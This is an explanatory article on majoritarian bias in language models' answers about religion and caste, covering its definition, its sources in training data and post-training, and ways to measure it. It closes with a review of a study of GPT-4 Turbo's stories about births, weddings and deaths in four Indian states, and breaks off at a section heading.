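# Majoritarian bias in language model answers about religion and minority groups, and how to measure it

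## What majoritarian bias means, and which majority is meant

Majoritarian bias is a language model's tendency to treat a dominant group's views, practices or facts as the norm when the question does not call for that group. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that produce text. People now ask chatbots tens of millions of questions about religion every week, but researchers have written little about how the answers treat different faiths. CEFE-AI, a research initiative of several faith-based universities, looked at 12,000 papers on bias in AI and found that 0.2%, or about 24, focused on religion, according to Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026).

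Suppose someone asks a chatbot "How do Muslims pray?" A typical answer might describe washing, turning towards Mecca, and praying at five set times a day, standing with folded hands and then bowing and touching the forehead to the mat. This is correct for most Muslims, but parts of it are wrong for most Shia Muslims, who usually stand with their arms at their sides, rest the forehead on a small clay tablet or another natural material, and often combine the five prayers into three sittings. Sunnis make up about 85% of the world's Muslims and Shias 10 to 15%, according to *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026). The answer presents the practices of the larger branch as those of all Muslims, which it could have avoided by saying "most Muslims" where practices differ.

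"Describe a wedding in India" is a slightly different case because it asks for only one wedding, which has to follow some particular tradition. An answer with a sacred fire and seven steps around it describes a Hindu wedding. Indian Muslims sign a marriage contract, Sikhs walk around their scripture, and Christians often marry in church. A single answer describing a Hindu wedding isn't evidence of bias. The model shows bias if it describes a Hindu wedding nearly every time, or if it presents the Hindu rite as simply "the Indian wedding".

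The condition at the end of the definition excludes questions that ask about the majority. A Sunni answer to "What is the most common form of Muslim prayer?" is correct. A user who has already mentioned being Shia has given the model information it can use in its answer. Majoritarian bias is easiest to see in the default answer, meaning what a model says when the prompt names no group and gives no information about the user. Raza Merchant, who founded a chatbot built on Shia sources, told Brown that general-purpose AI does not lack information about Islam but often lacks "the religious context needed to answer a Shia Muslim accurately". Merchant has a product to promote, but the complaint fits the prayer example well.

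### Hostility is a different fault

The best-known early finding about religion in language models was about open hostility. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained any item from a list of words such as "shooting", "bomb" and "kill". By that rule, 66 of the 100 were violent, compared with 13 to 15% for Christians. In a second test, GPT-3 completed the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. The strongest association they highlighted for another group was "money" for "Jewish", at 5%.

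The word list for violence was crude. It included "shot" and "ax" and allowed partial matches, so it would count a mention of a taxi as violence. It would also count one of the milder continuations printed in the paper, in which two Muslims order "two shots of vodka". But these false matches inflate the count for every religion, and it is hard to see how they could produce a gap of about fifty points.

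Abid and colleagues found a stereotype, in which the prompt names a group and the model attaches a trait to it. Majoritarian bias can occur without a hostile word or an unflattering trait. The two also need different fixes. Putting a flattering sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt cut violent continuations from 66% to about 20% when the researchers used the six adjectives that worked best. But this doesn't change which Muslims the model describes, so a developer could remove every violent continuation and still have a model that explains prayer as Sunnis perform it. The 66% figure is also out of date, because that version of GPT-3 lacked the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

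### Where an answer comes from

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which for GPT-3 was more than 570 gigabytes after filtering. As Abid and colleagues describe it, the model receives random snippets and has to predict the next word from the words before it. Doing this well requires knowledge of grammar and of which words tend to occur together. If most passages about Muslim prayer describe the Sunni form without using the word "Sunni", a description of the Sunni form becomes the likely continuation of a sentence about how Muslims pray.

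Next, in post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then adjust it towards the kind of answer that raters prefer. The raters may be people, or other models that apply written criteria. This stage shapes the model's tone, its caution and what it mentions, so it can weaken a tendency that came from the training text or add a new one.

When the finished model answers a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (or, often, piece of a word). These probabilities add up to 1 and together are called a probability distribution. The software draws one word at random according to this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. At a temperature of 1, which Abid and colleagues used, the draw uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

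The same question can therefore get different answers. Imagine a model that responds to "Describe a wedding in India" with a Hindu wedding 92% of the time. Someone who asks once will probably see a Hindu wedding and will have no way of knowing about the other 8%. A researcher who asks 100 times will see about 92 Hindu weddings, perhaps 89 or 95. That scatter is sampling error, and the usual way to express it is a 95% interval. For a share p observed in n answers, the interval is approximately

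p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate. For the GPT-3 result, p is 0.66 and n is 100. The square root is 0.047 and the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 57% to 75%. A count of 14 in 100, in the middle of the range for Christians, gives an interval from 7% to 21%. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Halving a margin requires four times as many answers.

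The interval accounts only for random sampling variation, not for a poor word list or an odd prompt. "Two Muslims walked into a" is an odd prompt because it sounds like the start of a joke.

In the imaginary wedding example, the model describes a Hindu wedding in 92 of 100 answers, which gives an interval from 87% to 97%. Hindus are about 80% of India's population, so the model describes Hindu weddings more often than a census would suggest, though a census may not be the right comparison.

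### Which majority

A reference distribution is a set of group shares or opinions that someone compares a model's output with. It might come from a census or a survey, or it might give every group an equal share. Choosing one is partly a choice of values and also a choice of population. The "majority" in majoritarian bias can be the majority of any of at least five populations.

The majority may be the group that dominates the training text, the largest group in a country, or the largest group in the world. A group can dominate the text without dominating any population, because its members write more, because they write in the languages that developers collected most, or because outsiders write about them a great deal. National majorities differ between countries. The Sunni account of prayer fits the majority in Egypt but a minority in Iran, where most people are Shia. Global and national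 rankings can also differ. Christians are the largest religious group in the world but a small minority in India.

A model's users are a fourth population, and OpenAI's figures for 2026 show how much it can differ from the others. ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion a week, according to *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) in The Christian Post, whose reporter reviewed OpenAI's analysis. From September 2025 to September 2026, about 45% of these requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Islam drew more requests than Christianity, although Christianity is the largest religion worldwide and Islam the second largest. Hinduism's 4% is also far below the Hindu share of the world's people, roughly one in seven.

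These are counts of requests, not of believers. One student writing an essay may make twenty requests. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* cautions that some requests may come from people who want to learn about a faith other than their own. Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and those about Christianity rose around Easter.

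The five religions add up to 86%. The other 14% amounts to nearly 10 million requests a week, which could concern smaller faiths, several faiths at once, or God in general. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about the practices of minority faiths such as modern Paganism and Witchcraft. Anyone who used the five published shares as a reference distribution would have no figure for Pagans, so they could not tell whether a model's answers mention Pagans too rarely.

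ChatGPT's user base is becoming more global and diverse, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A model trained mostly on English pages may well give new users from other parts of the world answers that reflect the defaults of English-speaking writers.

The fifth population is the people who rate answers during post-training. They need not resemble the model's users, let alone the world's population. If few of them know how Shias pray, nearly all of them will think an answer that describes only Sunni prayer is complete and will rate it that way, without any ill will.

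### When the dominant outlook is secular

The dominant outlook in a model may be secular. About 75% of the world's people have a religious identity, according to David Wingate, the computer scientist who leads the CEFE-AI work, in Church News' *Do AI models omit religion?* (2026). Yet *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* (2026), an article in The Economist, reports that the magazine's analysis found OpenAI's models more secular than the respondents in any country. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, describes a similar exercise by the magazine, in which 25 models answered the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in about 100 countries since 1981. Most of the models' answers leaned toward individualism and self-expression, but they were surprisingly far apart, so the models do not all share one outlook.

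A secular answer can be seen as either biased or neutral. Chatbots serve people of every faith and of none, so leaving religion out can seem to favour nobody. Chloe Lubinski, who leads research on "wisdom traditions" at the AI company Anthropic, says in *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* that the company is careful not to align its model "with any one tradition". In the Religion News Service report, the CEFE-AI researchers object to what they call an "exclusively secular framing" of questions about grief and major decisions, and Wingate expects faith to weaken if companies make secularism the default. The researchers' universities have a stake in this, but the objection has some force. Advice on grief that lists therapy, exercise and old friends is even-handed between Hindus and Catholics, but less obviously so between people who would turn to a priest and people who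 would not. However, sending every mourner to a priest would also make an assumption about what they believe.

"Dominant" in the definition must therefore cover the weight a group or outlook carries in the written record and among the people who build and rate models, as well as its numbers.

### The forms it takes

The bias can appear in several places, and each needs its own kind of measurement:

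- Who appears: over many answers to a prompt that names no group, one group turns up more often than the reference distribution would suggest.
- What is left out: an answer omits a group or perspective that is relevant to it, or gives it one line at the end.
- Framing: the wording places the reader inside one group, so that Christmas is "our" holiday and Diwali is "theirs".
- Accuracy: the model makes more mistakes about one group than about another when the questions are comparable.
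- Opinions: the model's answers to survey questions lie closer to the views of one group than to those of others.
- Unequal treatment: two questions that differ only in the group they name receive different advice.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may mention Sikhs often enough but get their beliefs wrong. The larger group also doesn't always have the advantage. In one study that Brown describes, researchers asked 20 models about changing religion, and their answers were generally more favourable to joining the Bahá'í Faith or Sikhism than to leaving them. Neither religion is large, but Catholicism, which is, was favoured in the same way.

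Researchers who study fairness in computing distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocational harm deprives people of something, such as a job, a loan or a place at a school. A representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group, or in its failure to portray the group at all. Most of the harm from majoritarian bias in a chatbot's answers is representational and therefore easy to dismiss, but it can also deprive people of something when others act on those answers. If an employer asks a chatbot for the Muslim holidays and grants leave only on the two Eids it lists, a Shia employee who wanted to mourn on Ashura has to work that day.

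## How a majority in the training data becomes the default answer

If a model asked to describe an Indian wedding describes a Hindu one in 92 of 100 answers, it may have inherited that skew from training text in which 92% of Indian weddings are Hindu. If only 80% of the Indian weddings in the text are Hindu, the other 12 percentage points are amplification, meaning that the output is more lopsided than the training data. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) separates these two causes and adds post-training as a further source of narrowing.

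Adding more text about Muslim and Sikh weddings would reduce a skew inherited from the training data, but a model that amplifies the skew could still leave those weddings out of nearly every answer. Nobody yet knows how to set each group's share of the training data to get a desired share in the output. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, list this as an open problem and note that setting the data share equal to the target is not enough.

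### Who writes the text, and in which languages

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the collection leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. The training data can therefore include a sermon from a church's public website but not a discussion in a mosque's private group.

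*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl are in English. Developers' choices then raise that share. Where developers have released or described their training data, it is often at least 90% English, according to Biderman and colleagues.

English text mentions Christianity more often than other religions. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an open collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in which "christian" is more common than other religious terms. Word frequency is a crude measure of what a model could learn about a religion, because some mentions contain very little about its doctrine. Some of the most skewed associations in the collection were phrases from dating advertisements, like "christian dating" and "jewish singles".

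A count of mentions also doesn't measure their tone. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) therefore scores both how often a word appears with a group and whether the passage portrays the group positively or negatively. For "arab", this method identified "generosity" as a positive association and "terrorist" as a negative one.

In smaller languages, the dominant religion in the text may not be the dominant religion of the speakers. Missionary organisations translate scripture into many languages that have little other text online. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) describes an audit of an early version of MADLAD-400, a web dataset that then covered 498 languages. The auditors found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them and Jehovah's Witnesses material in 37, but reported no significant amounts of Quran text in any. A model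 could learn the language of a mostly Muslim people largely from Christian scripture. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) warns about this mismatch.

Developers also filter the text for quality. FineWeb's developers built a smaller educational collection by having the language model Llama 3 score 460,000 pages for educational value, training a classifier on those scores and using it to keep 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. This raised the share of text about history, culture and politics and lowered the share about travel and entertainment. A filter like this could unintentionally shift the balance between religions, for instance by keeping encyclopedia articles about Christianity and dropping a travel page about a Sikh festival.

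### What a model learns from the text

Learning to predict text does not in itself amplify a majority, because a perfect learner that samples at a temperature of 1 would reproduce the shares in its training data. If 80% of the passages that begin "The wedding in Jaipur" go on to describe a Hindu ceremony, it would give Hindu ceremonies a probability of 80%.

Real models can offer fewer effective choices than the data, which researchers call mode collapse, or spread their probability too widely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) deals with both errors.

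A model can also lose rare facts during training. Each passage slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and later passages about other things adjust them again. Repetition reinforces a common fact, but a rare one can fade before it next appears. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) use this explanation, taken from earlier work on forgetting, to account for their findings about food and clothing.

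They studied OLMo-7B, whose developers published its training text, a corpus called Dolma. For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 continuations of sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They then searched Dolma for documents that linked each food or garment to the culture. If a culture stood out clearly from the others in these documents, they counted the item as memorised for that culture.

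Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items. The rank correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. For clothing, only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised items. Most answers were default items such as T-shirts and chicken, which the model gave for at least half of all cultures. The model also attributed items from well-documented cultures to others, such as the Japanese kimono to Koreans. The more documents a culture had on the topic, the more often its items appeared in answers about other cultures.

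Part of the correlation may be built into the method, because the test for memorisation relies on counting documents that mention the culture. The study also covers only one family of models and does not examine religion. Still, the same process would explain a model that gives the Sunni posture when someone asks specifically about Shia prayer, with the well-documented practice filling in for the poorly documented one.

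### Why post-training narrows the answers

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from models whose developers released the version before post-training (the base model) and the version after each post-training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of one such model, Olmo 3, by generating 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning.

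The version that answers directly kept 34% of the base model's diversity, and the version that reasons before answering kept 38%. The reasoning version lost most of its diversity in the first stage, when it learned to imitate example answers from just two other models. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, its diversity fell by 78%. The wording often stayed as varied or became more varied, so a user could see several differently phrased answers that all describe the same wedding.

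Some of this loss is an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. The researchers checked this on tasks with verifiable answers by measuring diversity among the correct answers only. By that measure, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, and 38% remained on a programming test. Making the same split for wedding descriptions would require first deciding which ones count as correct.

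Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times to choose between A and B, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. It chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. A model that always describes a Hindu wedding may therefore still be able to state how common other weddings are.

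To compare models before and after post-training, they used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. An output of 100/0 against a target of 70/30 is off by (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. For OLMo-2, the average distance over five targets rose at every stage:

- 0.236 for the base model
- 0.321 after it learned to imitate example answers
- 0.411 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers
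- 0.442 after training with rewards that a program can check

The base models were also inaccurate, and one did worse than its post-trained version. The base version of Meta's Llama missed a 70/30 target by 0.15, while the post-trained version missed it by only 0.02. These tests also state the target in the prompt, which a question about weddings does not. They show that post-trained models are bad at varying their answers on request, but they do not establish that the same thing happens with religious groups.

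### Why ratings may favour the typical

One explanation is that raters prefer typical answers, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call "typicality bias" in *Verbalized Sampling*. They connect it to findings in psychology that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They tested it on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer with the higher probability under a base model. The estimated strength of this tendency, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no tendency. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though, and typical answers may also be clearer.

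*Verbalized Sampling* then derives what such a preference does to a model. Suppose that an answer's reward is its real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability p under the base model. Post-training seeks the highest average reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The known solution multiplies each p by e^(reward/β). Among equally useful answers the usefulness term cancels, which leaves

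p × e^(α log p / β) = p^(1 + α/β)

With g for the exponent 1 + α/β, and after rescaling so that the shares add up to 1, the new share of answer i is

q_i = p_i^g / Σ_j p_j^g

This is the sharpening formula. When g is above 1, the largest share grows at the expense of the others. For example, Hindus, Muslims and everyone else make up roughly 80, 14 and 6% of India's population. If α = β, then g = 2, and the squared shares are 0.64, 0.0196 and 0.0036. Dividing each by their sum, 0.6632, gives about 96.5, 3.0 and 0.5%.

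| Exponent g | Largest group | Second group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.1% | 24.7% | 16.2% |
| 1 (no change) | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.003% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At g = 2, the largest group's lead over the smallest grows from 13:1 to 178:1, even though no rater has expressed a view about any religion. This would fit the "winner-take-all" pattern that *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) conjectured from stories set in India.

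This is a toy model, because real language models draw one word at a time, not one religion at a time. Suppose 60% of a model's wedding descriptions are Hindu and begin with one of six equally likely words, while 40% are Muslim and all begin with "Nikah", the Muslim marriage contract. Squaring the first-word probabilities gives 0.01 for each Hindu opening and 0.16 for "Nikah", which raises the Muslim share from 40% to 73%. Always choosing the most likely first word would produce only Muslim weddings. Sharpening favours the most predictable wording, which may not belong to the largest group.

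The formula also assumes that the answers are equally useful. If raters prefer answers that mention several traditions, the usefulness term no longer cancels, and post-training can broaden the range of traditions the model mentions.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) notes that typicality bias is only one proposed cause. Another is that post-training merges the preferences of different raters. If 70 of 100 raters prefer one answer and 30 prefer another, a single scoring system can rank the first above the second for everybody. Ratings can't explain everything, though, because Jang and colleagues found the same narrowing in a Mistral model that, according to its public description, was trained on example answers without any stage based on human ratings.

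Training examples can create a default. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Raters can also only choose among the answers they see, and a model usually writes those. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that one Llama model's candidate answers overwhelmingly reflected self-expression values, which skewed the recorded preferences in the same direction.

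### Choosing an output

The software that picks each word can sharpen the answers again through its temperature setting. A temperature of T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect on the next word as g = 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely word. In the toy model the exponents multiply, so post-training with g = 2 followed by a temperature of 0.5 gives g = 4, which leaves the smallest group with about 3 answers in 100,000.

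Raising the temperature does not necessarily undo this. Jang and colleagues calculated that, for some of their targets, GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70/30 split, but OpenAI's maximum is 2. A temperature that high would also make the rest of the sentence incoherent.

### Training on text that models wrote

Model-written answers end up on the web, and developers also deliberately use them as training examples. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 30% of the internet was AI-generated in 2025. It argues that repeated training on such text removes rare forms and viewpoints first, and that this harms small communities most because generated text can more easily outnumber what they have written themselves.

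In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) recalls experiments in which machine translation systems were trained repeatedly on their own output. The French word "présidentes", the feminine plural of "president", disappeared.

How far the minority's share falls depends on how much human text remains in the training data. The toy model shows this when each new model sharpens its training text with g = 2. If every generation trains only on the previous one's output, the group that starts at 6% falls to 0.5%, then 0.003%, then about one answer in a billion. If half of the text is always the original human text, the group levels off at about 0.1%, which is a severe loss but not extinction. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the most catastrophic results in this field often come from unrealistic experiments that replace all the human data.

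### Data, ratings or deliberate policy

A lopsided answer from a finished model could come from the training text, the ratings or a decision by the company that built it. Biderman and colleagues describe one such decision. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model itself.

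Studies of finished models have trouble telling whether a behavior comes from the training text or from developers' later choices. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, mentioned religion more often than other models did. The paper suggests that posts from the social network X may be the reason, but it could not rule out a deliberate choice. *IndiCASA* (2025) found less stereotyping about religion than about other traits in most of the models it tested, and suggests that developers may pay more attention to religion in post-training. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) treats differences between models, which accounted for 14.8% of the variance in its results, as a sign that post-training matters. This is weak evidence, because companies also use different training text.

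A better test would follow one model through its whole training:

1. Take an open corpus and count how many of its descriptions of Indian weddings belong to each religion.
2. Have the base model continue neutral openings, such as "The wedding in Jaipur began", several hundred times and count again.
3. Repeat this with the same openings after each stage of post-training.
4. Count the religions in the post-training examples and in the preferred and rejected answers.

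Suppose Hindu weddings make up 80% of the weddings in the corpus, 82% of those in the base model's output, 84% after the imitation stage and 97% after training on raters' preferences. Most of the increase would then come from the last stage. If the base model had already reached 97%, the ratings could not be the main cause. To distinguish raters' tastes from company policy, researchers would also need the instructions the raters received and any hidden text the company adds to prompts.

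The first step is hard because a search for "Sunni" would miss passages that describe Sunni prayer without using the word. Researchers would have to classify passages by the practices they describe.

Several studies have done parts of this plan. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted phrases in open corpora and compared the OLMo 2 base model with its post-trained versions to find out where models' statements about themselves come from. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in the web corpus and at least 2,398 times per billion in the post-training examples, which strongly suggests that the phrase comes from post-training. Li and colleagues linked a model's output to counts in its corpus, but they studied food and clothing, not religion. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared religious groups' opinions with those of base and post-trained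 models, but many of the models were OpenAI models whose training text is not public.

For caste, *Sima AIunty* (2026) tested how models rate potential marriage partners. A safeguard reduced a Llama model's preference for matches within the same caste, but the model still scored partners by how close their castes were. The paper suggests that this ranking may come from the training text and that the safeguard only hides it. It says that settling the question would require versions of a model from before and after post-training, as well as corpora with known differences in how much they discuss caste.

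No published study appears to have done the full comparison for religion. More generally, Biderman and colleagues write that the field lacks studies that quantitatively connect data imbalances to model biases across the whole of training. Someone who finds that a commercial chatbot describes Hindu weddings 97% of the time therefore usually cannot say which stage produced that figure.

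## Counting which groups appear when the prompt names none

The most direct way to look for majoritarian bias is to ask a model to write about people without specifying their group, then count which groups appear. A researcher writes an open prompt, such as a request for a story about an Indian wedding, and sends it many times, each in a new conversation so that earlier stories cannot influence later ones. Someone then labels each story with the religion or caste it depicts and compares each group's share of the stories with a reference distribution, usually a census.

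### Gap, ratio and chi-squared

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about Indian weddings, and 92 of the weddings are Hindu, 5 are Muslim and 3 are of other religions. The expected number for each religion is proportional to its share of India's population.

| Group | Stories | Expected | Gap (points) | Ratio | (Stories − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 92 | 80 | +12 | 1.15 | 1.80 |
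| Muslim | 5 | 14 | −9 | 0.36 | 5.79 |
| Other | 3 | 6 | −3 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The gap is the output share minus the reference share, in percentage points. The ratio is the output share divided by the reference share. The two measures can rank groups differently. Hindus have the largest gap in the table, but the proportional difference is larger for Muslims, whose output share is about a third of their reference share.

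The maximum value of both measures depends on the group's size. A group with 80% of the population can be overrepresented by at most 20 points, while a group with 30% can be overrepresented by up to 70. A gap of 15 points is therefore close to the maximum for Hindus but would be far from it for a small caste group.

The last column adds up to 9.09, which is the statistic for a chi-squared goodness-of-fit test. If a model drew its stories from the reference shares, the total for three groups would exceed 5.99 by luck in 5% of such experiments and 9.09 in about 1%, so luck is a poor explanation here. The statistic grows with the number of stories, so it does not measure the size of the bias. The same percentages in 1,000 stories would give 90.9. The test also becomes unreliable when a group's expected count falls below about five, which is common for small religions.

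### Births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states

The largest study of this kind on religion and caste is *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, by Agrima Seth and five colleagues. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories in English about births, weddings and deaths in Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Odisha. These events suit the method because Indian families usually mark them with rites that reveal their religion and often their caste.

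The researchers classified caste using the Indian government's categories. Scheduled Castes are mainly Dalits, whom higher castes once treated as untouchable. Scheduled Tribes are indigenous communities outside the caste system, and Other Backward Classes are disadvantaged castes in the middle. Everyone else belongs to the General castes. According to the paper, the first three groups make up 25%, 9% and 35% of Indians. That leaves 31% for the General castes, which are socially dominant but not a majority.

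Half of the prompts mentioned neither religion nor caste, and the researchers coded those stories for religion. The other half asked the model to mention the main participants' caste "if and where relevant", so the caste results do not come from a fully open prompt. Each half used three versions:

- The baseline asked for a story in a new conversation.
- The second version included the stories the model had already written and asked for "another" one.
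- The third also included them but asked for "a different" one.

With 100 stories for every combination of prompt, event and state, the total came to 7,200.

The researchers coded all the stories by hand. They coded a story as Hindu if it mentioned Vedic chants or food blessed in a temple, and as Muslim if it mentioned a mosque. They set aside about 8% of the stories because the religion was unclear. One of these described a birth with prayers, gods and a "Saathiya ceremony" that they could not trace to any religion. They checked each caste named in a story against government lists.

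Coding caste from characters' names would have been quicker but less reliable. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had models use names to sort Indian members of parliament into Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. In Bihar, where many surnames reveal caste, the models correctly identified 93.3% of the Scheduled Caste members. Names in Rajasthan gave fewer consistent clues. Two sets of stories with the same mix of castes could therefore produce different counts because they are set in different states.

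In the baseline birth stories, the General castes were overrepresented relative to their share of the population in every state, by between 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In the death stories, the gap ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. The researchers took the population shares from 2011 census data. India's main census that year did not count Other Backward Classes, so the caste shares are less reliable than the religious ones, but an error of a few points would not eliminate gaps this large.

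Asking for more stories changed the caste mix unpredictably. With requests for "another" birth story, the General castes fell below their population share in Rajasthan and Odisha but stayed above it in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. Asking for "a different" story brought Rajasthan close to its real proportions but left the General castes over-represented in the other three states.

The religious skew was harder to reduce. Baseline stories over-represented Hindus in all four states and for all three events. In Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh, this persisted even when the model's earlier stories were in its context and the prompt asked for a different one. About a fifth of the people in Uttar Pradesh are Muslim, so a Muslim wedding would have been a realistic alternative there.

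Some of the reported significance levels deserve caution. The chi-squared test assumes independent stories, which holds for the baseline but not for the other two versions, where the model's earlier output was part of its input. The researchers also didn't correct for running many tests. With 72 sets of stories, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Neither problem casts doubt on the large baseline gaps.

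### The Odisha exception and the invented castes

In Odisha, asking for another or a different story did reduce the Hindu share. Most of the new stories were about tribal rituals, and few were about Muslims. The researchers suggest this reflects Odisha's large tribal population, which is 22% of the state, compared with 13% in Rajasthan and 1% in each of the other two states.

Part of the shift may come from how the researchers coded religion. They counted tribal rituals under "other" religions, but the 2011 census recorded about 94% of Odisha's people as Hindu, so it must have counted most of the tribal population as Hindu. A story about a tribal funeral therefore lowered the Hindu share in the output, even though the reference data might well count the family it described as Hindu.

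The added variety was also superficial. Many of these stories called their characters "tribal" without naming a tribe. Others named castes that seem not to exist, such as the "Dashkumar" caste of Bijnor, which the researchers could not find in official lists or on the web. Such names were most common in Odisha, at 18.2%, compared with 4.9% in Tamil Nadu, 2.8% in Rajasthan and 2.4% in Uttar Pradesh. A few could be real communities, since the researchers note that minority castes are poorly documented. Still, a simple count would treat an invented caste or an unnamed tribe as a gain in diversity.

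### Too many marriages between castes

The stories contained far more inter-caste marriages than occur in real life, in all four states and with all three prompts. This surprised the researchers, who had expected few because many Indian families still disapprove of such marriages. The researchers counted a marriage as inter-caste only if the spouses came from different groups among the General castes, Other Backward Classes and Scheduled Castes.

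Their explanation is that the model may choose each partner's caste separately. If group i has share pᵢ, two independent choices give a mixed couple with probability

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

This comes to about 66% using the paper's national figures, leaving out the tribes. The researchers calculated it from each state's population, and the results largely matched the stories.

The match is less convincing than it looks, because the model did not choose castes in proportion to the population. Suppose 80% of the partners in its stories were General caste, 15% were from Other Backward Classes and 5% were from Scheduled Castes. If the model chose each partner's caste independently, only about 34% of couples would be mixed. A better check would calculate the expected rate from the caste shares in the stories themselves. The excess of mixed couples could also come from the conventions of fiction, since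 a couple who defy their families make a better plot. Words such as "barriers" and "acceptance" were typical of the wedding stories the model wrote when asked for another or a different one.

Whether models favour mixed couples depends on the task. When *Sima AIunty* had models rate possible marriage partners, the models rated matches within the same caste higher. A developer who looked only at the stories could conclude that a model doesn't favour same-caste couples and then use it in a matchmaking service, where it would.

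### Does the winner take all?

Seth and colleagues conjecture that the model has a winner-take-all tendency, which turns even a slight lead in the training text into near-total dominance in the output. They argue that because sources such as Wikipedia contain plenty of text about India's Muslims, the near-absence of Muslims from the stories must come from the way the model favours likely text. They therefore think more diverse training data might not fix it.

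This is an inference, because the researchers compared the stories with the census and could not see GPT-4 Turbo's training data. A model that amplified a skew in its training data and one that merely copied it could differ from the census by the same amount. Wikipedia has articles about Indian Muslims, but that doesn't show how common such text is in the training data.

The caste results also don't fit the simplest version of the conjecture, in which the training text mirrors the population. In that case, the Other Backward Classes would appear most often, because they are the largest of the four groups. Squaring the national shares, as in the sharpening formula with g = 2, gives them 42% of the output and the General castes 33%. For the General castes to lead by such margins, something must have favoured them before any amplification. The most likely explanation is that they write more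 of the training text and appear in it more often.

However, the model could write about other castes, since General castes fell below their population share in two states as soon as the prompt asked for another birth story. This supports the weaker claim that a model's default answer can leave out much of what it is able to produce. To test the stronger claim, researchers would need to compare the output of more than one model with its training text. According to the paper, the results should hold for other language models because they learn from similar text, but it tested only GPT-4 Turbo.

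### Which religion models give to invented people

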